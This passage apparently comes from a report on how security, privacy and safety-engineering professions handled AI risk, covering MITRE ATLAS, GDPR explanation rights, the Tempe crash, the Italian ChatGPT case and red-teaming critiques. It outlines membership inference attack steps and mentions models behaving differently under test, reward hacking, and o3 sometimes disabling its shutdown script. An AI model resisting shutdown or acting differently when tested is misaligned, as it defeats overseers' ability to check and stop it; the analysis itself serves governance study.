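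Siva Kumar and colleagues had asked for a shared catalogue of attacks. In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, released one called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) described securing machine learning as "an infosec problem". It said the matrix copied the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, so that analysts would not have to learn a new one. Attackers combine network attacks with attacks on machine learning. For example, they might get into a company's network with a phishing email, steal a model, and use the copy to work out how to evade the original.

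The partners renamed the matrix ATLAS in spring 2021, according to Eidson in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*. When the public website opened that June, the catalogue had 30 techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, 2021). *Updates* (MITRE ATLAS, 2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies, and introduces a grade for the evidence behind each technique. The lowest grade, "feasible", means that a technique has worked only in research. Security staff can use the grades to separate laboratory attacks from ones that criminals have used, which is roughly what Gilmer and colleagues had wanted seven years earlier. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly and has expanded its coverage of language models and agents, according to Cunningham and Dotter (2026) in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*.

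### Does the GDPR give a right to an explanation?

Unreadable models also concerned privacy lawyers, since people might demand to know why a model had decided against them. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, but even then the person can generally ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

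Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would in effect create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. Only recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, mentions an explanation of a particular decision, and recitals are not binding. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Wachter and her colleagues read this as a general description of how the system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, arguing that information is hardly meaningful unless it helps someone contest the decision.

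Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to an explanation mattered much. They thought explanations of complex models would often be of little use to the people who received them, and that most people had no time to pursue one. They put more hope in duties on the organisation, such as the data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the legal question in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. Wachter and her colleagues' narrow reading is therefore no longer reliable in the EU.

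The hospital agent doesn't have to explain sending a reminder, because that isn't a significant decision. It also moves appointments, and postponing a suspected cancer patient's scan by six weeks probably would be significant, while moving a routine eye test by a day would hardly count. Because the agent uses health data, Article 22 would allow such a decision only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The hospital's general grounds for handling the data are not enough. Britain loosened its version of the rule in 2025 but kept restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data. The data protection officer should let the agent offer patients a choice of times and have a nurse decide on any long delay. The nurse must really consider each case, because the Article 29 Working Party did not accept token human involvement.

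### Membership inference

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2017), by Reza Shokri and colleagues, showed how to find out from a model's outputs alone whether a particular person's record was in its training data.

1. The attacker trains several imitation models on similar data. The attacker knows exactly which records each imitation learned from.
2. The attacker compares the imitations' answers on records they have seen with their answers on new ones. Models are often more confident about records they have seen.
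3. The attacker trains another model to recognise this difference, then applies it to the target's answers.

Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on models they had trained on shopping records. It was typically right 94% of the time on Google's service and 74% of the time on Amazon's, while guessing would have been right half the time. Membership in the training data can be very sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who learned that Mary's record was in the data would also learn her diagnosis.

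These percentages exaggerate what a snooper learns about most people, because the experiments used equal numbers of members and non-members. Suppose a snooper has 10,000 candidates, of whom 100 were in the training data, and the attack classifies 94% of each group correctly. It will flag 94 members and 594 non-members, so a flagged person has only about a 14% chance of being a member. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers should stop reporting average accuracy and instead report how many members an attack can identify with almost no false alarms, because an attack that does poorly on average can still expose a few people with near certainty.

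The finding gave differential privacy a new use. In 2016, Martín Abadi and colleagues had shown how to train a neural network with differential privacy, though this usually made the network somewhat less accurate. In 2018, Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards argued that a model that leaks its training data might itself legally count as personal data, and that a person could then perhaps demand to be removed from it.

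The security and privacy professions had found the same problem here. The organisations in the Microsoft interviews cared most about attacks that could breach privacy, though only three of them picked membership inference as the worst attack.

### Accidents without an attacker

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and five co-authors, brought alignment research closer to safety engineering by defining its subject as accidents. It meant unintended and harmful behaviour that arises when designers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process, or make other mistakes in building the system. It expressed support for work on privacy and security but set both aside. It explained its five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot:

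- The robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest route across the room.
- It covers up a mess so that it no longer sees one.
- It can't ask its owner about every object, so it has to learn from little feedback what to throw away.
- It experiments with a wet mop near an electrical socket.
- It applies habits from an office to a factory, where they are dangerous.

The first two problems are misspecified objectives. The last, known as distributional shift, is related to misgeneralised goals. All of them concern what a designer might do to the robot. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (written in 2020, published in this form in 2024), Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe compared three of the problems with real cases to look for aspects that the definitions had missed. A fatal crash in Arizona shows that the definitions had missed a lot.

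### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The software's designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

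The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait a second, to prevent false alarms from causing violent braking. The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour, so it was 23 metres from the point of impact when the wait began and 4 metres from it when the wait ended. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking system built in by Volvo, the car's manufacturer. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

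The safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone, which the NTSB named as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers, and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager, and a few months before the crash it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The board also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of such tests.

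No sensor had broken. As with the Therac-25, the company had relied on its software without an independent safeguard. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* could describe part of this accident, such as a model meeting a situation its designers had not planned for. It had no category for a reduced crew or an inattentive state government, both of which a safety engineer would include in the control structure.

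### UL 4600 and AMLAS

Two documents soon adapted the safety case to systems that learn. Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation, published UL 4600 in April 2020 for self-driving cars and other autonomous products. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University led the drafting. The standard requires the developer to write a safety case and an independent assessor to check it, and it gives both of them long lists of points they might overlook. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no design.

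UL 4600 also calls for developers to keep testing the argument in the safety case after launch. Suppose the argument includes the claim that a car recognises people pushing bicycles. If a car in service fails to recognise such a person, the developer has to treat the failure as evidence against the claim, even if the car stops in time for some other reason. The standard is voluntary, and a third edition replaced the earlier ones in 2023.

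Researchers at the University of York, Habli among them, published the AMLAS method in 2021. (The name stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems.) It covers the learned component and has six stages:

1. Establish what the wider system needs from the model to be safe. For example, a car must stop for people on a crossing.
2. Turn this into requirements that engineers can test, such as detecting a person from 50 metres away, in rain and at night.
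3. Show that the training and test data cover those conditions.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made.
5. Verify the model with data that its developers did not use.
6. Install it and check that it still meets the requirements within the whole system.

Each stage comes with a template for that part of the safety case, so a critic can ask, for example, how many of the night-time pictures showed rain. This improves on the Department of Defense's 2012 rule, which called for an analysis of the code but did not mention data. But AMLAS was designed for a model that has a definite task and learns it once from labelled examples. The hospital could use it for a program that spots tumours in scans, but could not get past the third stage with its rented language model because it has no access to the supplier's training data.

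### Thirty practitioners on their work

Standards for cars did not help people who assessed search engines, chatbots and image generators. Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who dealt with the "social and ethical risks" of machine learning, such as discrimination. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers, and none was an expert in safety engineering.

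The practitioners had no common definition of risk. Some looked for harm to users or marginalised groups, others for breaches of the company's published AI principles, and a few for human rights violations. One product manager said that sociologists think about harm, while engineers think about failure.

An assessment usually began with someone reading about similar technologies and imagining the worst that could happen. Engineers then ran tests, for example to see whether a model was less accurate for some groups. Managers reviewed how the product team had worked. Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but a review that teams can skip will not cover every product. After launch, practitioners had no rigorous way to discover harm and relied on reports from users, journalists and outside auditors.

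They named four groups of obstacles:

- **Incentives.** Companies rewarded product teams for launches and researchers for publications, and risk assessment could delay both. The people who found a problem often had no authority to fix it.
- **Time and data.** A research manager described having a month to build a set of test cases for a product, which meant thinking up everything that could go wrong.
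- **Missing perspectives.** The assessors knew that they had blind spots, including an American outlook on products that people used worldwide. Bringing in outsiders took time that they did not have.
- **Uncertainty.** They could not tell whether some harms were 10% or 90% likely. One researcher found it very difficult to get anybody to write down a model of the entire system.

The interviewers then introduced FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with a new surgical technique. They spent about five minutes explaining each method and ten discussing it. The practitioners strongly agreed that such methods would give their work more structure. FMEA seemed familiar to some, but several noticed that it largely leaves out the people around a system. They liked that STPA starts with those people and what they stand to lose, though an ethicist warned that a diagram of controls and feedback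 would rely on poor substitutes for social phenomena.

Both methods were hard to apply to the model itself. FMEA requires a list of functions, but the functions of a large model are spread through its weights. The practitioners also wondered how to analyse a language model that had no defined use, or had a great many uses. They doubted that their employers would adopt either method, and one manager thought companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person".

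First impressions after 15 minutes are weak evidence that a method works. The accounts of obstacles deserve more weight because they come from the practitioners' daily work, although four of the six companies were large multinationals and practitioners elsewhere may face different obstacles. Martelaro and colleagues, in an earlier study that Rismani and colleagues cite, interviewed eight practitioners and reached a less encouraging conclusion, that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

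Even a perfect hazard analysis would not address whether a product should exist. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that guesses people's gender from their faces. FMEA might make the software slightly safer, but it would not address the objection that this judgment should not be automated at all. The privacy profession's necessity test has an advantage on this question, at least in principle.

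### Trying the methods out

Some of the same researchers then used the methods themselves. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues analysed image generators at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the generator with filters in a product, and an artist's use of the product. They gathered information from 15 artists and eight people who built or evaluated such models. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

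| Stage | Failures found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the models | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |

Many of these problems, such as filters that let sexual images through, were already known. Others were less obvious. A filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data might also remove new English words, which often originate in marginalised groups, so the generator would serve artists from those groups badly. STPA also revealed problems between teams. Ethics staff might send their filtering requirements too late, or the product team might never see what the filters had blocked.

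The researchers could do all this without knowing how the image model worked, which is both an advantage and a limitation of the approach. They did not analyse the model's internal design, because they found it hard to divide into parts. They also could not check most of their predictions, since the failures had not happened yet, and even a long list of possible failures may leave out important ones.

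In a second trial, *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues applied STPA to the risk scores that many American doctors and pharmacists have to consult before they supply opioids. The system's stated aims didn't match: the public aim was to reduce addiction and overdoses, but the score was built to minimise drug diversion, meaning the illegal sale or misuse of prescribed drugs. Jatho and colleagues concluded that the system might cause deaths instead of preventing them. After states adopted monitoring programmes, prescribing and diversion fell while overdose deaths rose, but this doesn't prove that the scores did harm, because deaths could have risen for other reasons.

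Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, made the general case for applying system safety to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He drew seven lessons from Leveson's work and argued that a hazard analysis should cover the model, its users and the institutions around it, including informal ones. He also argued that people affected by the system should take part alongside engineers. This approach fits Tempe and the opioid scores well, but it has the weakness that the image trial exposed. An analyst can treat the model as a box that may issue a wrong command, but somebody still has to study what is inside to estimate how often, or under what conditions, it will do so.

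### Alignment concerns the professions had taken up by 2022

The opioid scores are a case of misspecified objectives, the only one of the five alignment concerns that a profession had clearly taken up by 2022. Safety engineers had looked for harm from systems that work as specified since long before machine learning, and STPA needed few changes to apply to it. But most of this work came from researchers who studied companies from outside. Security staff had not taken up the concern. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked only about malicious attackers in their interviews and expressly left out reward hacking, such as the robot covering up the mess. Privacy officers had not taken it up either, because they examined the purposes of organisations rather than the objectives of models.

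UL 4600 and AMLAS only partly covered misgeneralised goals. Both make developers ask whether a model will work in unfamiliar conditions, but they focus mainly on mistakes such as overlooking a pedestrian. The AI that Langosco and colleagues trained to collect a coin failed in a different way, running skilfully to the far end of the level even when the coin was elsewhere. If its developers had followed AMLAS and verified it on new levels with the coin at the far end, it would have passed.

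None of the professions had a method for dealing with a model that behaves differently under test without having been programmed to. They did know of cases where people had designed a product to do so. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. The EU later added tests on public roads, an approach that assumes the car's software can't detect a road test.

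The NTSB dealt with a driver who could have stopped the car but wasn't looking, and Article 22 of the GDPR lets people ask for a human to review a decision. Neither covers loss of control in which a machine resists being stopped. Article 22 also comes closest to addressing the gradual loss of human influence, but it protects one person against one decision. A hospital could comply with it every time and still hand over most of its scheduling to machines within a few years, and no assessment that the three professions used in 2022 required anyone to track how much had been handed over.

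## How privacy offices took on AI governance, from 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Four months later, Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI shut off access there. The EU's AI Act was still a draft, but the GDPR already applied because the text used to train language models contains a lot of personal data.

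### The block on ChatGPT

The order followed a bug. On 20 March 2023 some users saw the titles of other people's conversations, and strangers could have seen the names, email addresses and last four card digits of some paying subscribers. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) recalls four concerns behind the order:

- OpenAI had not properly told people that it was using their data, including people who had never used ChatGPT.
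- It had no legal basis for training its models on personal data.
- ChatGPT's statements about people did not always match the facts.
- It did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13, so children might get answers unsuitable for them.

OpenAI fixed the bug the same day, and a security team might have closed the case then, but the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked why the company had the data at all.

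On 11 April the Garante offered to lift the block if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met those seven. It had published a notice about training, given users a form to keep their conversations out of training, and given Europeans a way to object or ask for deletion. New users had to enter their date of birth. The Garante had also told OpenAI to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training. OpenAI chose "legitimate interest" instead, which allows an organisation to process data without consent if it has a lawful interest and needs the data to pursue it, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh that interest.

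The age check was weak because it relied on what the user typed. In September OpenAI proposed using an outside company, Yoti, which could estimate age from a selfie with an error of 1.79 years. That error is too large to tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old, though Yoti could also check identity documents.

### The fine and its annulment

In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described as the first for generative AI under the GDPR. It came to 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, according to Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*. The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It had found five infringements:

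- **Breach notification.** OpenAI told the Irish regulator about the bug within 72 hours and assumed that Ireland would inform the others. The Garante, with 440 affected users in Italy, said that OpenAI should have told it directly.
- **Legal basis.** OpenAI could not show that it had chosen one before the launch.
- **Transparency.** The privacy policy was only in English, was hard to find, and did not explain the training.
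- **Age checks.** There were none.
- **Disobeying an order.** One of the nine conditions was an information campaign agreed with the Garante. OpenAI ran a newspaper interview and advertisements without agreeing them first.

The finding on legal basis shows how heavily privacy regulators rely on documents. The Garante objected that, on launch day, OpenAI had no record of choosing a legal basis for the training. The first draft of the company's DPIA was dated 24 February 2023, 12 weeks after the launch. Because the objection was to the missing record, OpenAI could have broken the rule even with a valid legal basis. The Garante left it to Ireland to decide whether legitimate interest could justify the training.

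In March the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance, annulled the Garante's whole decision to fine OpenAI without examining any of the infringements. Under the GDPR, a company established in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it has its main office. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings and nearly nine months before it decided on the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended by then. The court held that if a company establishes its main office in another EU country before a regulator reaches a final decision, the pending case passes to that country's regulator. Otherwise, judges would have to examine an infringement to decide which regulator had jurisdiction over it.

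In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations, which remain undecided. This may take a while. In January 2025 the regulator was still in court over a May 2018 complaint about Meta, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

An order to stop probably has more effect than a fine on a company that wants to keep its users. The block led OpenAI to change its product in 29 days, while the fine came 18 months later and no longer exists.

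### Inaccurate statements about people

In 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's regulator under the GDPR's accuracy rule. It acted on behalf of a man who ChatGPT had said was convicted of murdering two of his children. He had never been accused of any crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

The Garante cited inaccuracy as a reason for the block but not for the fine. It considered the inaccuracy a continuing infringement, so even by its own reading of the rules it had to send this part of the case to Ireland. OpenAI argued that it had always warned users not to treat ChatGPT as a source of facts, and that no language model can be fully accurate. A task force of European regulators had already considered this argument in May 2024. It accepted that the training was meant to build a language model and not necessarily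 to provide accurate information. But users are likely to believe what they read, so the task force thought that OpenAI must warn them and that warnings alone did not satisfy the accuracy rule. Garante Privacy called the legal question far from resolved.

The rule was written with databases in mind, where a clerk can correct one line of a patient's record. A model's weights contain no such line for the false claim that a man killed his children, because the model generates the claim when somebody asks about him. OpenAI can filter answers that mention him, but this doesn't change the weights. In 2023 the Garante had already asked for deletion wherever correction was technically impossible. When OpenAI replied, it was still researching how to make corrections.

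The accuracy rule gives the data protection officer a say in the clinical safety officer's main worry about the hospital's messaging agent. A message that wrongly tells a patient to keep taking blood thinners before an operation is an inaccurate statement about her treatment. But the rule applies equally to a message with the wrong room number, so the data protection officer needs someone else to judge which errors could kill a patient.

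### When a model itself counts as personal data

If a model's weights contain personal data, anyone who stores the model is processing that data, and the people concerned may have rights over it. European regulators disagreed about whether weights do contain personal data. Hamburg's regulator argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store it. The Irish regulator asked for a common view from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national regulators sit together, and the board adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December.

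The EDPB rejected the claim that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. Such a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is "insignificant" that someone could extract data about people in the training set from the model, or obtain such data, intentionally or not, by querying it. Regulators must decide case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

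This brought the security profession's evidence into privacy law. The opinion's list of evidence a developer can show a regulator includes tests against membership inference and against attacks that make a model recite its training data. But the opinion gives no number for "insignificant". If testers send a model 30,000 questions and obtain nobody's data, the true disclosure rate could still be almost 1 in 10,000 by the 3/n rule. For the hospital agent, that would mean nearly one disclosure a day. An attacker would also choose questions more cleverly than the testers did.

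The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not make its later use unlawful. If the model still contains personal data, a regulator can order remedies up to deletion of the model. An organisation that uses someone else's model should check appropriately how the developer trained it, for instance whether a court or regulator has found an infringement.

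That last check would now be little help to a hospital that rented its model from OpenAI. The Italian finding is void for reasons unrelated to the training. PPC Land reports that Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent, but they applied a different law. The hospital's data protection officer would therefore have to question OpenAI directly. If the hospital trained the model further on its own patients' messages, it would also have to answer the EDPB's questions itself.

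The European Commission's proposed amendments of November 2025 would state in the GDPR that developing and running AI can be a legitimate interest. Developers would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights and give people an unconditional right to object. The amendments would also add an exception for sensitive data, such as health details, that remain in a training set despite efforts to keep them out. These changes are not yet law, because the member states and the European Parliament still have to agree on a text. The provision on legitimate interest would matter less than the controversy suggests, since legitimate interest can already justify training in some cases under Opinion 28/2024. The exception for sensitive data would change more, because legitimate interest alone has never been enough for such data.

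### What the IAPP's surveys measured

While regulators argued about models, companies had to decide which of their staff would deal with AI. The usual evidence that they chose privacy staff comes from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the profession's main membership body. Its figures are easy to confuse, because 57% appears three times with different meanings:

| Figure | Published | What it measures | Survey |
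|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | December 2023 | Privacy teams that had acquired additional responsibility for AI governance | 2023 |
| 63% | January 2024 | Organisations that had given their privacy team responsibility for AI governance, including 16% where it led | 2023 |
| 57% | With the full 2023 results | Respondents using AI who complained of a lack of control over its deployment | 2023 |
| 57% | 2025 | Privacy as a function that has, or will have, additional responsibility for AI governance | 2024 |

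The first figure is from IAPP (2023), a press release, and the second is from IAPP (2024), a one-page summary. Both draw on the same survey. They may differ because a team that was in charge of AI from the start has not acquired anything "additional", but this is a guess, since neither document includes the survey question. It is safest to say that about six in ten respondents reported some role for their privacy team, and about one in six said it led.

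The IAPP sent 43 questions to its members worldwide and received just over 500 responses from more than 50 countries between May and July 2023, according to LaLonde and Kanthasamy's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*. A company that left AI to its engineers and has no privacy team is unlikely to employ an IAPP member, so the survey would miss it. The true share of organisations that turned to privacy staff is therefore probably lower than the survey found.

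The association surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries in spring 2024. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) reports that 77% of organisations said they were actively working on AI governance. Privacy had primary responsibility in 22% of cases, legal and compliance in another 22%, IT in 17% and security in only 5%. Safety engineering does not appear among the leading functions.

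The 2024 survey also suggests that most organisations, even among the privacy profession's own contacts, were giving the extra work of AI governance to several departments rather than to privacy staff alone. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) asks "Which organizational functions have or will have additional responsibility for AI governance?" Privacy came first with 57%, followed by legal with 55%, security with 53% and IT with 52%.

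Where the privacy office had primary responsibility for AI governance, 67% of respondents were confident that their organisation could comply with the EU's AI Act, against 52% overall. The EU was still finishing the Act in spring 2024 and nobody had yet had to comply with its main duties, so these figures don't show whether organisations could actually comply.

### A certificate, a job list and the security chief

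A third of the respondents in 2023 complained of a lack of training and certification in AI governance. The IAPP sells both, and printed this finding above an advertisement for its AI Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate. The demand may well be real, but the association had a financial interest in finding it.

In 2026 the IAPP tried to establish what AI governance professionals do. Its staff collected public job advertisements from January to July that asked for AI governance work, and combined them with its surveys and other organisations' research. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* sorts the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. It describes each job using a template from the EU's cybersecurity agency. Casovan concludes that AI governance is not one job and warns that departments with unclear roles duplicate each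 other's work. No type is named after security or safety engineering, although parts of both would fit under "technical", "risk" and "assurance".

Security chiefs have meanwhile moved closer to privacy work. Gu, security chief for China at the consumer health company Haleon, argues in *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance* that most organisations already know they should collect little data and use it only for stated purposes. Gu says they struggle to enforce this once an AI tool can search internal documents. Technically, applying a rule against unnecessary data then means restricting which files the tool can open, using access controls that the security team runs.

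Gu also discusses the records that AI tools leave behind. The hospital agent would produce over 3.6 million messages a year, and a log of its prompts and replies would amount to a second set of medical records. Administrators might be able to read it, and the supplier might keep a copy. Many systems also convert documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that let software search by meaning, and these can remain after someone deletes the original. The data protection officer should decide how long the hospital needs these records, and the chief information security officer should check that they are deleted. Gu does not want security chiefs to take over privacy. That seems right, because they could use the logs to investigate attacks and might prefer to keep everything.

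### Article 27 and the DPIA

The AI Act gives privacy offices a second assessment to write. Article 27 requires some organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk AI systems. It resembles the DPIA but differs in several ways:

| | DPIA | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Personal data processing that is likely to be high-risk | First use of an AI system in most of the sensitive areas that the Act lists |
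| Who must do it | Any controller | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to assess and price life or health insurance |
| What it must justify | That the processing is necessary and proportionate | Nothing equivalent |
| What it says about people in charge | No specific requirement | How humans will oversee the system, and how the organisation will handle complaints and harm |
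| What the regulator does | Advises before the start if the residual risk is high, and can forbid the processing | Receives the results |

The new assessment is wider because it covers harm that does not come from personal data and requires the organisation to say what it will do when something goes wrong, a familiar question in safety engineering. It is also weaker, because an organisation can describe a serious risk, notify the authority and go ahead, as long as it meets the Act's other requirements. Organisations can reuse relevant answers from a DPIA, so many privacy offices will probably add a few pages to their existing form.

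The duty has been postponed and is due to apply from December 2027. Casovan reports in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that speakers at the IAPP's 2026 congress in Brussels had moved on from general introductions to the Act and were discussing how to implement particular technical standards.

If the hospital were in the EU, Article 27 might not apply to its agent. The Act's list includes systems that triage emergency patients, but not ones that send reminders. An agent that decides which worried patients reach a nurse is close to doing triage. The data protection officer could reasonably ask for the assessment even if Article 27 didn't require it, because the questions about oversight and complaints are useful and take little time to answer.

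### The privacy framing and the five alignment concerns

Both assessments start from an organisation with a purpose and a person its system affects. This works fairly well for misspecified objectives. Suppose the hospital tells the agent to reduce missed appointments, and the agent does so by offering patients who often miss them only inconvenient slots that they will decline. The stated purpose would pass because it is legitimate, but the GDPR also requires fair processing, and the patients who never get a convenient slot are identifiable people who can complain. A careful officer could catch the problem, though nothing in the DPIA would prompt anyone to compare the instruction with what the agent does.

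The form has nowhere to record a misgeneralised goal, which a model picks up in training, because the GDPR recognises only the purposes of people and organisations. A supplier that used patients' messages for its own purposes would become a controller, but nobody's legal status would change if the model pursued a misgeneralised goal. The hospital would still be responsible for the consequences, which helps an injured patient afterwards but doesn't help the officer foresee the injury.

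Deceptive behaviour under test makes a DPIA unreliable. The officer may record the test results accurately, but those results are misleading if the model behaved differently because it was being tested. The same problem applies to Opinion 28/2024, since a model that recognised an extraction test could withhold personal data that it would later give to somebody else.

The Italian case illustrates the profession's assumption that a company can stop its own system. The Garante's order worked because OpenAI could switch off access from Italy, and regulators address orders to companies on the same assumption. Gradual loss of human influence still goes unnoticed because each assessment covers only one use of data or one AI system.

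Privacy professionals have a good reply to some of this. A DPIA must consider risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which the Article 29 Working Party read as covering free speech, freedom of movement and protection from discrimination as well as privacy. The GDPR's preamble also mentions physical damage, so an officer may treat a fatal message about medicines as a data protection risk. The law already provides for human oversight too, since Article 14 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be built so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The article also names the tendency to trust a machine too much, which contributed to the crash in Tempe.

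The reply is right about the scope of the law, but an officer cannot learn from a broad phrase how to look for a harm. Article 14 requires a way to stop the system but does not specify how to test whether a capable model would interfere with it. An officer filling in a form that covered only whether a shutdown procedure existed would have answered "yes" even for o3, which sometimes disabled its shutdown script. To look for such harms, a privacy office would have to borrow methods from the other professions, such as listing the agent's unsafe commands with STPA or hiring a red team.

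### AI that improves itself

By the end of 2026 the IAPP was telling its members about dangers far from data protection. Zweifel-Keegan's 4 December column for privacy professionals, *A view from DC*, discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. It cites a warning from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, that AI research might speed up so much within a couple of years that people could no longer understand or respond to catastrophic risks. Alignment researchers share this concern about loss of control.

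Zweifel-Keegan observes that earlier laws on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) treat each model as a finished product to be reviewed at certain points. New proposals focus instead on the speed of development. A bill in the US House of Representatives would require developers to report quarterly on how far they have automated their research and how closely people supervise it. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors.

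Some people at the IAPP's events worry that fear of catastrophe can overshadow the problems of AI already in use. Casovan reports this concern from a panel in Brussels that she took part in, which distinguished catastrophic risk from the "high risk" of the AI Act. Casovan sees common ground between the groups focused on each risk in their demand for human oversight and independent audits. Both groups do want these things, but they differ on what the human overseer should do. Under the AI Act, a nurse might overrule an agent about one patient's appointment. Under the proposals on self-improvement, the overseer must be able to tell whether a model is safe to use in building the next one, which a privacy officer's training does not cover.

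These are two opinion columns, and the IAPP takes no position on policy, so they show what its members are reading about more than what they do at work. Most members' employers would not have the new duties. In the 2023 survey, 72% of organisations relied on other companies in some way to integrate and deploy AI, as the hospital does. Although no DPIA template includes the question, the hospital's data protection officer could still ask the supplier how much of the model other models built and who checked that work.

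## How security teams took on language models and agents, from 2023

Security staff have long examined systems they don't fully understand by attacking them. AI companies borrowed this practice and its name, red teaming, but used it for a different purpose.

### What red teaming came to mean

An AI company's red team usually sends a model requests designed to make it produce something harmful, and the developers later adjust the model. Khlaaf objected in March 2023 that, unlike a security red team's staged attack, this does not test detection or response. She suggested calling it boundary testing or stress testing, in which engineers feed a system unusual inputs to find out how it fails.

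Suppose testers get the hospital's messaging agent to recommend a dangerous dose, and the supplier adjusts the model so that it stops. The hospital still doesn't know whether anyone would notice if the agent sent a different dangerous dose to a real patient, or how long it would take to switch the agent off. Khlaaf worried that borrowed security terms would give people false confidence in a product that had not met the security profession's standards.

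Khlaaf also objected to threat scores. Some researchers had proposed rewarding the public for reporting harmful AI behaviour, as software companies do for bugs, and ranking the reports with a scheme such as DREAD. She replied that DREAD and CVSS rate vulnerabilities, not harms. Suppose the agent explains surgical preparation less clearly to patients who write poor English, and some of them arrive having eaten breakfast. DREAD rates how easily an attacker could exploit a problem, but this problem has no attacker. Khlaaf would start with a hazard analysis and treat threats as one kind of hazard within it.

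Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed recent red-teaming exercises in industry and the research literature. They found it unclear what "red-teaming" meant or what role it could play in regulation. They accepted that companies might use it effectively in private, but thought that presenting it as a solution to every risk verged on "security theater".

### Microsoft's experience with 100 products

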